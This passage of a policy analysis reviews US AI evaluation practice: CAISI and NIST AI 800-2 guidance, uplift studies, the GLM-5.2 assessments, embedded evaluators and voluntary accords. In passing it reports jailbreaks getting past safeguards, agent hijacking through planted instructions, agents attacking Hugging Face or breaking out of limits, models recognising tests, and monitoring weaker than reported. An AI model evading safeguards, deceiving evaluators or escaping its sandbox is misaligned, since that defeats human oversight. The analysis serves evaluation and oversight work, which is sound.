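Many of these problems would be less serious if researchers reported them fully. One interviewee complained that developers' model cards often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or did an intensive planning exercise. Researchers expected three of the 16 studies never to be published, for commercial or security reasons.

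Two outside documents already offer advice. *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of general-purpose AI (GPAI) evaluations. The International Network refers readers to it for advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is more prescriptive, and each of its 33 guidelines has a rationale, instructions and supporting evidence.

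NIST covers benchmarks and uplift studies in separate drafts, while RAND covers both in one document and adds suggestions that apply to several kinds of evaluation. Separate documents are easier for a specialist to use, but an evaluator who needs both methods might prefer RAND's arrangement, because a benchmark and an uplift study of the same danger should at least share a definition of it.

NIST could add the most by setting conventions for control groups, because different teams' results are comparable only if they use the same kind of control. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees wanted standard control conditions for common settings. Guidance on blinding graders would add less, since a research team can do that without government help.

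### Measuring the strength of safeguards

In the trial that used biosecurity questions, nearly 90% of participants reported no difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safety filters. The participants were novices, so the filters took very little effort to get past. Some of that information may be harmless by itself, and a filter that blocked all of it would also obstruct students and doctors. But the result shows why evaluators have to test safeguards as well as read the developer's description of them.

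Safeguards include trained refusals, filters that check questions and answers, and limits on who can use a model. Two accurate reports on the same safeguard can give very different impressions of its strength. For example, one team might make 1,000 attempts to get past a filter and report that it blocks 98% of them. Another might report that two specialists, after 30 hours of work, found a way past the same filter that worked on almost every harmful question. The second report is more useful to a government worried about a determined attacker, who needs only one such method and can then share it.

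The hours a team spends trying to break a safeguard also need context. Two specialists who know how the filter works may need 30 hours where outsiders would need 300, and a developer that watches for attacks might have closed the specialists' accounts on the first day. A team that fails to break the safeguard in 30 hours should report that result and not call the safeguard secure.

A developer can count every blocked request across its service and knows how its filters work, but it has a commercial interest in a good result. A government evaluator such as UK AISI or CAISI has less reason to favor the product and can imitate an outside attacker, though its time with the model may be short. A developer's block rate therefore can't be compared directly with the hours a government evaluator takes to achieve a first successful attack.

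NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026, is the closest thing it has to a common language. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and focuses on agents. NIST intends it to inform other standards and future practice guides. With shared terms, two evaluators could establish that they had tested against the same kind of attacker, but they would still have to decide how long to keep trying and when to count an attack as successful.

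A practice guide on safeguards could start with a short list of things to report: the testers' skill, their knowledge of the system, the hours they spent, the share of harmful questions the model answered once they had bypassed its safeguards, and how good those answers were compared with an unprotected model's. Evaluators could publish all of this without revealing the bypass methods, which they would have to give to the developer privately so that it could fix the weakness.

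Developers can also withhold a capability from most users. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein, against 14 targets. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company added that protein design and other research biology capabilities weren't available for general access in its most capable model. Restricting access is probably a stronger barrier than a filter, because most attackers never get to use the capability. An attacker might now lie on an application form or steal a researcher's account, so evaluators should care more about how carefully the company checks its applicants than about the hours spent trying to fool the model.

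### CAISI and tests of behaviour

Evaluators put models in situations where they could misbehave and record how the models behave. These tests look for harm that an agent causes without any user asking for it, which safeguards against misuse do little to prevent. Capability tests don't show whether a model would cause such harm, because a model that could sabotage its developer's research might never try.

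Several organisations publish such tests. UK AISI has tested models for sabotage in a simulated AI laboratory, and Apollo Research tests for deception. Anthropic's system cards include automated audits of Claude's behaviour. METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misaligned models.

CAISI doesn't appear to have published a comparable test. NIST's list of CAISI news includes evaluations of Chinese models and joint work with UK AISI, but none of the short entries clearly announces a test of whether a model deceives its developer or resists human control. CAISI may still have run one. The joint work could have covered behaviour, and CAISI may run unpublished tests under its voluntary agreements with developers.

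The omission fits the remit that NIST sets out for CAISI, which focuses on "demonstrable risks". This makes some sense, because if a model finds a software flaw, others can check that the flaw exists. If a model behaves badly in an invented scenario, people can dispute whether the scenario was realistic, and if it behaves well, it may have recognised the test. Rates of misbehaviour are also hard to interpret because evaluators deliberately choose tempting situations. For instance, Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate in Anthropic's weakened sandbox doesn't mean that the model would misbehave in 3.1% of ordinary jobs.

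But the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI make it difficult to exclude behaviour from the category of demonstrable risks. CAISI itself advised evaluators in October to plan for agents that break out of their limits. If this is likely enough to justify drills and monitored networks, it would be odd to consider it too speculative to measure.

CAISI has also come close to measuring behaviour in other work. Its search for cheating counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. Evaluators can learn quite a lot from a failed attempt about what a model is inclined to do, though nothing about whether its score is inflated. CAISI is also responsible for checking foreign systems for backdoors. This is difficult for much the same reason as looking for a tendency to deceive, since both may appear only under particular conditions.

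CAISI has drafted guidance on uplift studies, even though the science is immature and a government standard written too early could entrench bad studies. The same is true of behaviour tests, but a first document on them wouldn't need to specify scenarios or an acceptable rate. CAISI could ask evaluators to report how they chose the scenarios, what they allowed the agent to do, how many runs they made, and how often the model suspected a test, all of which researchers already know how to do.

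### Whether benchmarks were the right place to start

The argument for starting with automated benchmarks is mostly practical. When a new model comes out, an evaluator can rerun the same questions and compare the results, whereas an uplift study needs a new group of people. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking for results from another model, as if the uplift study were "a static benchmark that you can just rerun". METR similarly concludes from the biology trial that rigorous long-term studies don't fit developers' release schedules.

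Automated tests are also likely to be the first that new third-party evaluators run, according to the International Network, so guidance on them reaches the people who most need it. Much of NIST AI 800-2 also applies to other methods. Someone running an uplift study, for example, should state its purpose, report an interval for the result and claim no more than the evidence supports.

The argument against CAISI's approach is that it standardises automated benchmarks, the kind of evaluation that matters least for severe risks. *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations* ranks methods from multiple-choice questions, through open-ended questions and long tasks, to uplift studies, which are the most expensive and the most realistic. Smith reports that benchmarks are weaker when a person is part of the process; many of the worst misuse scenarios centre on a person. Paskov and colleagues go further and say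 that benchmarks alone are poor predictors of real effects, especially on strategically important tasks.

Guidance can also shift effort towards the methods it covers. A developer with a limited budget may improve its benchmark reports, which readers can now check against a government document, and leave its safeguard tests unchanged. Paskov and colleagues warn of a similar risk in uplift research, where shared task libraries might lead researchers to converge on what is measurable rather than meaningful.

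METR proposes a separate series of trials, ideally every six months, to validate benchmarks. Suppose the best models' scores on a biology benchmark rise from 40% to 70% over a year, while novices using those models do no better in the laboratory. The benchmark would then be a poor indicator of danger from novices. If laboratory success rose along with the scores, officials could rely on the benchmark between trials and still have a result in time for each release. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* similarly recommends benchmark-based estimates for routine monitoring and human studies for the highest-priority dangers.

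METR says the main obstacle to those trials is a shortage of talent more than money, particularly of people who are excellent at running operations. Better written guidance won't fix that. METR also expects many critical threats to require trials that are much harder to design, and wants researchers to start piloting studies of how AI helps experts. An expert with a model may be more dangerous than a novice with one, but far fewer experts are available to recruit.

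On balance, it was reasonable for CAISI to start with automated benchmarks. In January 2026, a small improvement in the tests that everyone runs was probably worth more than detailed advice on trials that few could afford. Choosing uplift as the next subject also makes sense, because uplift studies help people find out which benchmark scores to worry about. Delaying guidance on evaluating behaviour is harder to justify, because companies are already giving agents access to their systems, and a laboratory trial with novices can't show whether an agent will stay within its sandbox.

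## What reports disclose and why scores for one model differ

Most people who rely on an evaluation result will know only what the evaluator published. The last two practices in NIST AI 800-2 cover reporting. Under practice 3.2, evaluators share the details of the protocol and the data. As quoted in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, CAISI asks them to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", and it lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Under practice 3.3, evaluators limit their claims to what they tested. Smith reports that CAISI warns against stretching benchmark results beyond their intended scope.

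Suppose the chemistry company reads that a model scored 75% on 200 exam questions. With the prompt and settings, the company could repeat the test. With a list of right and wrong answers, it might find that the model missed nearly every question on chromatography, which is most of the company's laboratory work. The transcripts might then show that the model's chemistry was correct but it misread the tables.

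*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for a requirement, which is stronger than "consider." The Princeton researchers want CAISI to present transcripts as necessary for judging an agent's safety, as well as useful for reproducing results. They are right about agents, but for a multiple-choice exam, a list of the model's answers provides most of the benefit and is much easier to publish.

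Canada's industry department (ISED) gives evaluators similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, but adds that they should withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. That seems sensible, though a lot depends on who decides which details are sensitive.

### GLM-5.2 in several tests

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

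UK AISI also ran GLM-5.2 on its own cyber tasks. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, and included GLM-5.2 for comparison. The joint scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | CAISI | Other evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | A score that CAISI says it reproduced | 91.4% ± 2.0 | – |
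| Coding in general | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.6 on a private benchmark | – |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | No cyber results at release | 21.4% ± 0.9 | 24.4% in the joint test |
| Cyber ability in general | No cyber results at release | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones (UK AISI) |

CAISI found no sign that Z.ai had misreported its scores. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers, and repeated Z.ai's tests on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics exam to check that its setup worked. It says the results matched, but it doesn't print Z.ai's scores beside its own, so readers can't see how closely.

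The largest disagreement is about coding. CAISI relies on PortBench, its private benchmark, in which a model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 scored 42%. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published in May, CAISI (2026) scored Opus 4.6 at 60%. On the public SWE-bench Verified, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.6 at 79%, a gap that could be chance.

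We would expect this pattern if GLM-5.2 had trained on public problems or others like them. But rewriting a whole program is a different task from fixing one bug, and Opus 4.6 may simply be better at it. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they can't see PortBench, though CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description. Z.ai's claims have the same weakness, since the first improvement it lists on its model card for *GLM-5.3*, the next version, is a 50% gain on an in-house coding benchmark.

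The cyber estimate has better support, since UK AISI reached a similar answer with its own tasks. UK AISI puts GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. It gives a range because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks, but matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on simulated networks.

Even CAISI's own scores for one model on the same benchmark can differ. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score rose from 21.4% in CAISI's report to 24.4% in the joint assessment. If each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. A change in the setup is more likely, but the published scores don't show what changed.

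### Why CAISI's SWE-bench scores run low

CAISI notes in both reports that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task), the scaffold and the token budget.

In its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its explanation, answer and confidence. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Every model in CAISI's table scored between 95% and 100% on these benchmarks, so omitting the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from level with the others to clearly last. CAISI doesn't make clear whether the other models received the same prompt.

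CAISI ran its SWE-bench agents in the simple, general-purpose scaffold that comes with UK AISI's Inspect software. A developer can instead use a scaffold it has built around its own model.

The budget for each SWE-bench problem was 500,000 "weighted" tokens, which is a much larger allowance than it appears. CAISI uses this formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

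An agent rereads its own history at every step, so its total input grows quickly. Suppose it writes 100,000 tokens and reads 300,000 different ones, but rereading brings its total input to 10 million. Its weighted count is 100,000 + 69,000 + 200,000, or 369,000, which is within CAISI's budget of 500,000 even though the agent has processed about 10 million tokens. Comparing that budget directly with another evaluator's limit in ordinary tokens would make CAISI seem far stricter than it was.

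The token budget may still have cut off some runs. CAISI could settle this by publishing the share of failures that ran out of tokens. A developer that reports 80% where CAISI found 75% may have been honest, so CAISI's scores are better for comparing models than for checking a developer's claim. A cap does affect models unequally, though, because a model that reasons at length reaches it sooner.

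### CAISI's ratings

CAISI combines its benchmarks by estimating a capability for each model and a difficulty for each task. It assumes, as the simplest statistical model in NIST AI 800-3 does, that the log-odds that a model solves a task equal the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts the capabilities to a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, and a gain of 200 by about three.

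CAISI gave these ratings in May, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 is rated 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. It should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and more than 99% of the time on an easy task that DeepSeek solves 95% of the time. A benchmark of easy tasks would therefore barely separate the two models. DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points, plus or minus about 54 if the two errors are independent, so CAISI reasonably calls those two ratings similar.

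These intervals don't cover the choice of benchmarks, which mattered more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked those on which DeepSeek did badly, but another evaluator could commit in advance to a different set and get a different lag.

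CAISI also had to choose how to weight its benchmarks, and in May it gave equal weight to cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A company that only wants a coding assistant has no reason to use those weights. The July report has no score for abstract reasoning and includes a new cyber benchmark, so "overall capabilities" may not mean quite the same thing in the two reports.

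### CAISI's reports and its own guidance

CAISI follows practice 3.2 fairly well in disclosing settings. In the GLM-5.2 report, it states the scaffold, the budgets and the version of the model it ran. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai itself seems to serve one. It marks scores it estimated from a subset of tasks. It also says it tested the American models' capabilities with their system-level safeguards off, whereas the public versions have them on.

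Someone trying to repeat the tests would still run into trouble:

- CAISI prints the mathematics prompt but not the others, and it doesn't give the number of attempts per question.
- It ran ExploitBench with a setting called AutoNudge, which it doesn't explain.
- It used 489 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified without giving a reason.
- It describes the SWE-bench score as the share of tasks solved in May and the share of test cases passed in July. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek are the same in both reports, so one description is presumably wrong.

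The report is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value as of 17 July. CAISI either mistyped a date or revised the report without noting the change.

CAISI's reporting of uncertainty has improved. NIST's earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a table of scores without intervals. In May CAISI gave intervals for the overall ratings only, and by July it gave a ± figure for nearly every benchmark score. The July table doesn't define the ±, but the figures match one standard error, which the report's charts also use. GLM-5.2's score of 75.3% ± 2.0 on SWE-bench Verified therefore corresponds to a 95% interval of about 71% to 79%.

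Some of these standard errors may be too small. On PUMaC, a set of 55 mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% ± 1.4. Those figures are consistent with four attempts at each problem, 210 correct answers out of 220, and every attempt counted as independent. If the model tends to miss the same problems each time, the standard error for similar new problems could be as high as 2.8 points. NIST AI 800-3, which CAISI helped write, advises evaluators to state whether a score describes the fixed questions or similar ones. CAISI doesn't do so here. The omission changes little in this case, because all five models in the table score above 90% on PUMaC and on three of the eight other benchmarks. A bigger problem is that these four benchmarks are close to saturated.

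Neither report includes item-level results or transcripts. This doesn't breach the guidance, which lists item-level results only as something evaluators should consider including and describes sharing transcripts as an emerging practice. ExploitBench transcripts may contain working attacks, which is a good reason to withhold them. But the questions in GPQA-Diamond and SWE-bench Verified are already public, and a list of which ones GLM-5.2 got right wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. It would let readers compare models question by question and check whether the extra mathematics attempts were independent. CAISI could publish such a list for PortBench too, using task numbers in place of the tasks.

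CAISI is more careful about its claims, in line with practice 3.3. It writes that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open-weight models against hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions in an agent's emails or documents. The hedge is justified because the adaptive attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. CAISI also notes that its biology safeguard test measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives, but not whether its answers are accurate. A confident but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure, although it might not help anyone do harm.

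CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 show why such limits matter. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals), but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit as an agent. An evaluator who ran only the first test could have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that the model refuses most malicious cyber requests. CAISI reports both results and adds that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove all its refusals.

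The headline claims are less precise. CAISI wrote in May that DeepSeek V4's capabilities "lag behind the frontier by about 8 months". The 8-month estimate depends on the 16 benchmarks used for the ratings and the weights CAISI gave them, but readers who repeat it are unlikely to mention either.

### What CAISI publishes about American models

CAISI's news list on the NIST website includes several assessments of Chinese models from 2026, but no comparable report on an American model that CAISI tested before release. The one joint pre-deployment test on the list dates from when CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute.

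The reports on Chinese models also include American ones. The July report gives scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on every capability benchmark. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives only a group average for American models, 76.2% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview had led CAISI's earlier table with 57.2%. Newer models or a different setup could explain the rise, but readers can't check without scores for each named model.

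CAISI has practical reasons for treating the two groups differently. It can download an open-weight model without permission, but it needs the developer's cooperation, under a voluntary agreement, to test a closed model before release. A developer may cooperate less if it expects CAISI to publish its model's faults. Publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it could also help attackers.

These are good reasons to delay a report and remove some details, but they don't justify publishing nothing after a model's release. UK AISI depends on the same companies, yet it published an evaluation of GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but UK AISI said a configuration problem had prevented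 it from verifying the final version. A customer would learn more from that admission than from a statement that OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak.

CAISI's approach also makes it harder to judge developers fairly. CAISI showed that DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks made V4 Pro look about six months more advanced than CAISI's benchmarks did. An American developer's choice might be just as flattering, but CAISI has not published that comparison for one. To its credit, CAISI also reports results that favour the Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro costing less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it compared costs.

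### UK AISI and the system cards on the same items

The next table compares the GLM-5.2 report with UK AISI's 2026 publications and Anthropic's 2026 system cards. UK AISI publishes both research papers and assessments of single models, and the papers are usually more detailed.

| What readers need | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Anthropic's system cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Both stated | Stated for GPT-5.5, including what it couldn't verify | Separate results for some versions with different safeguards |
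| Prompts and scaffold | Scaffold named; one prompt printed | Prompts published in its study of computing budgets | Effort setting given for main results |
| Budget and attempts | Budgets given; attempts missing | Both given in its study of computing budgets | Five attempts for most main results in June |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors for most scores | Intervals or margins of error in its statistical papers | Often only the number of attempts |
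| Item-level results | None | Mostly success rates for its private cyber tasks | Mostly averages |
| Transcripts | None released | Staff read them before publishing capability results | Rates from automated reviews, such as test awareness |
| Limits on claims | Usually clear, except in headlines | Notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders | METR disputes how well the evidence supports one major risk claim |

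None of the three routinely gives outsiders enough of the raw record to recheck a result. UK AISI comes closest, in its study of computing budgets on public benchmarks. Readers of a system card have to trust the developer's account unless an outside evaluator has seen more than the card contains.

### Who decides what outsiders may publish

Developers have begun to give some evaluators that kind of access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees' and compared these staff to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

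The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers and the bank can't remove them, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Still, this arrangement is a clear improvement on METR's summary of its pre-release tests of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four embedded assessors, as it explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that specialises in the internal workings of models). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

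The agreed scope may limit a report more than the redactions do. An assessor who agrees to study a model's reasoning may never see how the company responds to security alerts, so there is nothing to redact. Readers may assume a favourable report covers more than it does. Assessors should state their scope at the top of each report and list any access requests the company refused.

A delay can also make a report much less useful. Suppose an assessor finds a week before a launch that a model often hides its mistakes, and the company asks it to delay publication by six weeks. By the time the finding appears, customers will have been using the model for over a month. A short delay to fix a security hole is reasonable. For other findings, the assessor could at least publish the date it finished and the length of the delay.

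Redactions are hardest to judge from outside, because "confidential" can cover a dangerous method, a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. An assessor can partly solve this by stating whether the redacted material made its conclusion more or less favorable to the company. METR did something close to this in October.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in its models was low. METR examined this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October.

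METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason the risk is low matters because models keep getting more capable. If it is low because the safeguards work, it may stay low with a stronger model, but if it is low because the model can't do much damage, it needs to be reassessed with every new release. By the time Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, METR's agreement about July was already weak evidence that the new model was safe.

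METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Checking the reasoning in the public version would not have revealed this. METR's readers still can't examine the examples, but they know that the omitted evidence was unfavorable.

METR also depends on access that Anthropic could end, which gives it a reason to be gentle. Its published criticism suggests it wasn't very gentle here. But one critical review is limited evidence about how the arrangement will work when a finding could stop a profitable release.

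## How voluntary guidance gains force in the United States

NIST can't make anyone follow its voluntary draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, but others can, for example through a contract. A chemistry company could buy a model under a contract that requires the seller to test it as the draft recommends and hand over the results. If the seller then skipped the tests, the company could sue for breach of contract.

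Federal agencies can do the same when they buy AI. Legislatures can refer to outside standards in statutes, and courts can consider published advice when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Companies may also follow an agency's advice because they want to keep working with the agency. CAISI's guidance could gain force in any of these ways, but so far nearly every agreement, order and law involved refers only to evaluation in general.

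### Testing agreements with developers

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to MeriTalk, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the main terms. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments. In slides from March, NIST (2026) adds that developers waive the terms of service that would forbid CAISI from jailbreaking their models. CAISI shares its results with developers confidentially to improve safeguards and develop evaluation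 methods.

These private exchanges could spread CAISI's methods without anyone citing a document. For example, a developer might find little in its own hacking test, then learn that CAISI got working attacks from the same model with a much larger token budget. The developer would then have a strong reason to use a larger budget when testing its next model.

Outsiders can't tell how often this happens. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models, but it has published few of these evaluations. NIST's announcement doesn't mention NIST AI 800-2 or any other guidance document. It also doesn't mention a duty to submit every new model or a penalty for withdrawing.

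CAISI also has research and data-sharing agreements with organisations including METR, Scale AI, RAND and several universities. NIST says these agreements give CAISI access to private benchmarks and let it share benchmarks that it has improved. An organisation that receives an improved benchmark from CAISI will probably adopt some of CAISI's choices with it, even if nobody there has read the guidance.

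### Federal purchasing

In March 2026, CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles shared purchasing for the federal government. The memorandum concerns USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI tools for tasks such as writing code and summarising documents. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will select and interpret benchmarks for the platform. GSA wants clearer and more consistent ways to test systems before agencies use them in real work.

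NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises agencies "methodological guidelines for pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring performance after deployment. It doesn't name NIST AI 800-2, although CAISI had released the draft nearly seven weeks earlier. NIST's slides from nine days after the announcement list the draft under the task in the administration's AI Action Plan of publishing guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations. Agencies are therefore among the draft's intended users, but that doesn't oblige them to follow it.

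The memorandum could still influence sellers. If agencies compare document summarisers on benchmarks that CAISI chose, a company that wants to sell to them has a good reason to run the same benchmarks first, with the same settings. It also has a reason to tune its product to those benchmarks, so CAISI would need to keep some questions private.

A contract clause would have more force than voluntary guidance. An agency could require every bidder to report its token budget, number of attempts and a confidence interval, and a bidder that refused would lose the sale. NIST did not mention such a clause in its announcement.

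On 2 June, OpenAI proposed something similar for the whole federal government in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a "procurement gate" among the blueprint's most important requirements. It objects that OpenAI lists these as obligations when they are really a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The objection seems right. An agency can't refuse to buy models that fail an evaluation until somebody has decided which evaluation counts and what failing it means, and CAISI's guidance doesn't set a pass mark.

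### The classified hacking tests

On the same day, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the hacking abilities of AI models. Models above a certain threshold become "covered frontier models", and the director of the NSA decides which ones qualify.

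The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

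The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge, with NIST's director among the officials they consult. It doesn't name CAISI or its guidance, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations. This is plausible because CAISI chairs a government taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, which includes representatives from the NSA and CISA.

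In early August, a White House official said that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Because the White House kept the text private, outsiders can't check whether the tests follow CAISI's own advice on elicitation or uncertainty. The order allows officials to share assessments where appropriate, so a developer may learn its result, but smaller companies and universities can't copy the tests without seeing them.

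The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary "in name only". On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

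These events are good evidence that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. They are weaker evidence about the framework, which wasn't finished until August, and the think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The pressure also came from export controls, a legal power separate from CAISI's guidance. A developer that fears another export order will pay close attention to what officials want, but following NIST AI 800-2 may not satisfy them.

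The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomes the order as a step in the right direction but considers voluntary frameworks insufficient. The institute doubts that the government can make an unwilling company follow the framework. Publishing the criteria would do little about that, though it would help with the Center for American Progress's fear that the president can hold companies to whatever he likes.

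### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. CAISI has announced testing agreements with four of these companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) and with Microsoft, which did not sign the accord. It has not announced agreements with Meta or NVIDIA.

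*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the board then oversees everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

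The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

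Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also notes that the signatories promised independent assessments without defining who is qualified to conduct them, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give experienced evaluators months of access to its staff and systems, another could hire the firm that designed its controls to spend a week checking them, and both could claim to have kept the promise. This gap is real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them.

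CAISI's evaluation guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers how to run and report a benchmark. An auditor could use it to check the tests that are supposed to warn a company about a dangerous model, but it offers no criteria for judging whether a board committee is independent or whether an auditor has a conflict of interest.

None of the four layers gives CAISI a role, but the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Starting from CAISI's drafts could save them a lot of work, though they could also write less demanding rules themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard and in many ways a positive step. How good that standard is will depend largely on whether anyone outside the six companies can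 see and criticise what they agree.

### Three state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". When these developers release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of these risks and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

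California's law refers to standards without naming a document, and NIST AI 800-2 doesn't clearly qualify. NIST is a national body, but it issued the draft as guidance, not as a standard. It invited comments from industry, which doesn't amount to a consensus. The law also only requires developers to describe their approach, so California would struggle to penalise one for leaving the draft out.

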